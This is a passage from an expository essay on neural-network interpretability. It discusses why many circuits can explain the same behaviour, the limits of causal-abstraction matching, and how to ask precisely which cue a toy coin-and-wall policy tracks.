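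When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations (labelled circuits) rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

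There can be a fact about how a network works even if it has several perfect circuits. The either-cue policy's coin route and wall route each reproduce its behaviour in training because the policy has two working routes. The circuits conflict only if we assume that exactly one of them is right.

The labellings are ambiguous for a different reason, as another of the paper's XOR networks shows. In that network, one unit takes input from two earlier units, labelled NAND (on unless both inputs are on) and NOR (on only if both inputs are off). Some labellings treat the later unit as OR, which is on if either earlier unit is on, and others treat it as a copy of NAND. The two labels disagree only if NOR is on while NAND is off, which never happens, because NAND is on whenever NOR is. The either-cue and coin-only policies likewise disagree only when there is a wall but no coin. We could choose between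 the labels by forcing NOR on and NAND off and recording the later unit's response.

These results therefore mainly show that the criteria are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed when many fit the same limited observations, and using more targeted interventions when a network has several sufficient pathways.

Some explanations that look different also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions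 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search under the same conditions also produced different circuits, probably because a greedy search must choose between redundant connections.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. The tests detected the difference in the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components. The main result does not rule out specialization at a finer level, such as individual features inside a component.

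Weak criteria can also make a network appear to use a cue that it ignores. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a method that matches each variable in an algorithm to a pattern of activity in a network, then tests whether changing the variable and changing the pattern have the same effects. It reports a theorem from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if we allow arbitrarily complicated matches.

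Restricting the method to simple matches doesn't fully solve this problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear match can pair a feature the network merely encodes with an unrelated direction that controls its output. They found such false features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

An intervention can make the wall-only policy appear to use the coin. Suppose the policy has an unused coin unit g, which is 3 with a coin and −3 without, and a movement unit m, which is 1 with a wall and −1 without. The policy moves if m is positive. An empty scene gives (g, m) = (−3, −1) and a coin alone gives (3, −1), so the policy stays put in both. Suppose we then treat the diagonal direction, along which g and m increase equally, as the "coin feature", and copy its value from the coin scene into the empty one. This adds 3 to both units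 and gives (0, 2), so the policy moves as if the coin controlled its movement. Showing the policy a coin alone would reveal the mistake.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived match gives a kind of control over a network. They think a match is a good explanation only if it also helps us predict behaviour on new inputs or after further training. By that standard, "this policy tracks the coin" is a useful claim if it correctly predicts the policy's behaviour in levels where the coin has moved. If two explanations give the same predictions for every intervention and every new case, there may be no fact about which is right, but the choice would make no observable difference.

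### An incomplete question

The question "Which cue does the policy track?" does not specify what we would change, what we would hold fixed, or which situations we mean. Once we specify these, the question has a definite answer for each policy.

| Completed question | Either-cue | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| With both cues in view, does hiding the coin stop the movement? | No | No |
| With only a coin in view, does hiding it stop the movement? | Yes | Yes |
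| With both cues in view and the wall detector frozen, does hiding the coin stop the movement? | No | Yes |
| With both cues in view, does hiding both stop the movement? | Yes | Yes |

We could add a row for any other change to the cues or the detectors, and each would have an answer, but none of them would identify "the cue". If a house has two front doors, nothing in it fits the description "the front door", although nothing about the house is indefinite. Similarly, "the cue it tracks" can fail to refer to anything even when everything about the either-cue policy is determinate.

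Similar arguments apply to goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise a measure on which a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and which it would follow if we separated the cheese from its proteins. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so random wandering fits the goal perfectly. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we could even describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

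These arguments show that the answer depends on choices we make, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it once we have chosen one. Suppose all four combinations of coin and wall occur equally often in a set of levels. "It moves when there is a coin" correctly predicts the either-cue policy's behaviour in three of the four cases, and so does "it moves when there is a wall". "It moves when there is a coin or a wall" is right in all four. In the original training levels, all three rules are always right. Each rule's score depends on the set of levels, but for a given set it is a fact about the policy.

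A simple answer is enough for the coin-only policy, because hiding the coin stops the movement whether or not there is a wall. With redundant cues, the completed questions have different answers, so any simple answer leaves something out, and this approach gives a list of experiments instead.

### One movement, one episode and the whole policy

The range of situations matters even for the backup policy, whose structure seemed to settle which cue it tracks. The policy follows the coin when both cues are in view and the wall when only a wall is. Suppose that in 100 decisions after training it sees both cues 10 times, only a coin 10 times, only a wall 60 times and neither 20 times. It moves 80 times and follows the wall in 60 of those movements, even though "the coin, with the wall in reserve" correctly describes how the policy is built and how it behaved in training.

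The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. We therefore can't infer what it does in general from one of its choices, or infer what led it in a particular maze from a general tendency to go to the cheese.

The leading cue can also change during an episode. Suppose the backup policy needs ten steps to reach the end of a level. The wall is visible throughout, but an obstacle hides the coin during steps 4 to 6. The wall is the leading cue during those three steps, and the coin is the leading cue during the other seven. The agent never pauses, so these changes don't show in its behaviour.

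The agent's arrival depended on the wall, although the coin led seven of the ten steps. Without the coin, the wall would have led all ten steps and the agent would still have arrived. If we had hidden the wall instead, the agent would have taken three steps, lost sight of the coin and stayed there. The either-cue policy would behave in the same way, with both cues leading whenever both were visible.

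### Differences in words and differences in fact

Someone who knows everything about a policy would predict the same experimental results whichever of the five answers they accept. But someone who hears only the answer would learn more from some answers than from others. Suppose the policy has just moved right with both cues in view.

| What the person hears | Hide the coin | Hide both cues | Hide the coin and freeze the wall detector |
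|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, with the wall in reserve | Moves | Stops | Stops |
| Each cue was a cause | Can't tell | Stops | Can't tell |
| Only "coin or wall" was the cause | Moves | Stops | Can't tell |
| Indeterminate which cue, but "coin or wall" was a cause | Moves | Stops | Moves |

We can predict the result of the third experiment in the last row only if we assume that a working backup would have made the coin determinately the cause. Someone who insists that the question is incomplete would just report the result of each experiment.

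For the either-cue policy, most of these differences are about words. An individualist can add that each cue was enough and neither was necessary. A collectivist can add that both detectors were active and each sent a sufficient signal. Someone who thinks the matter is indeterminate can accept both additions. All three then make the same predictions and differ only about whether to call a single cue a "cause".

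Whether a policy is the either-cue policy or the backup policy is a factual question, as the last column shows, and so is whether "coin or wall" describes one detector or two. A policy might have a single detector that responds to anything found at the end of a level. It would behave like the either-cue policy on all four inputs, but silencing its detector would stop every movement, whereas silencing one of the either-cue policy's detectors would leave the other route working. The difference matters to anyone who wants the agent to stop following walls. Disconnecting the wall detector from the movement would be enough in the either-cue policy, but disconnecting the single detector would also stop the agent from following coins.
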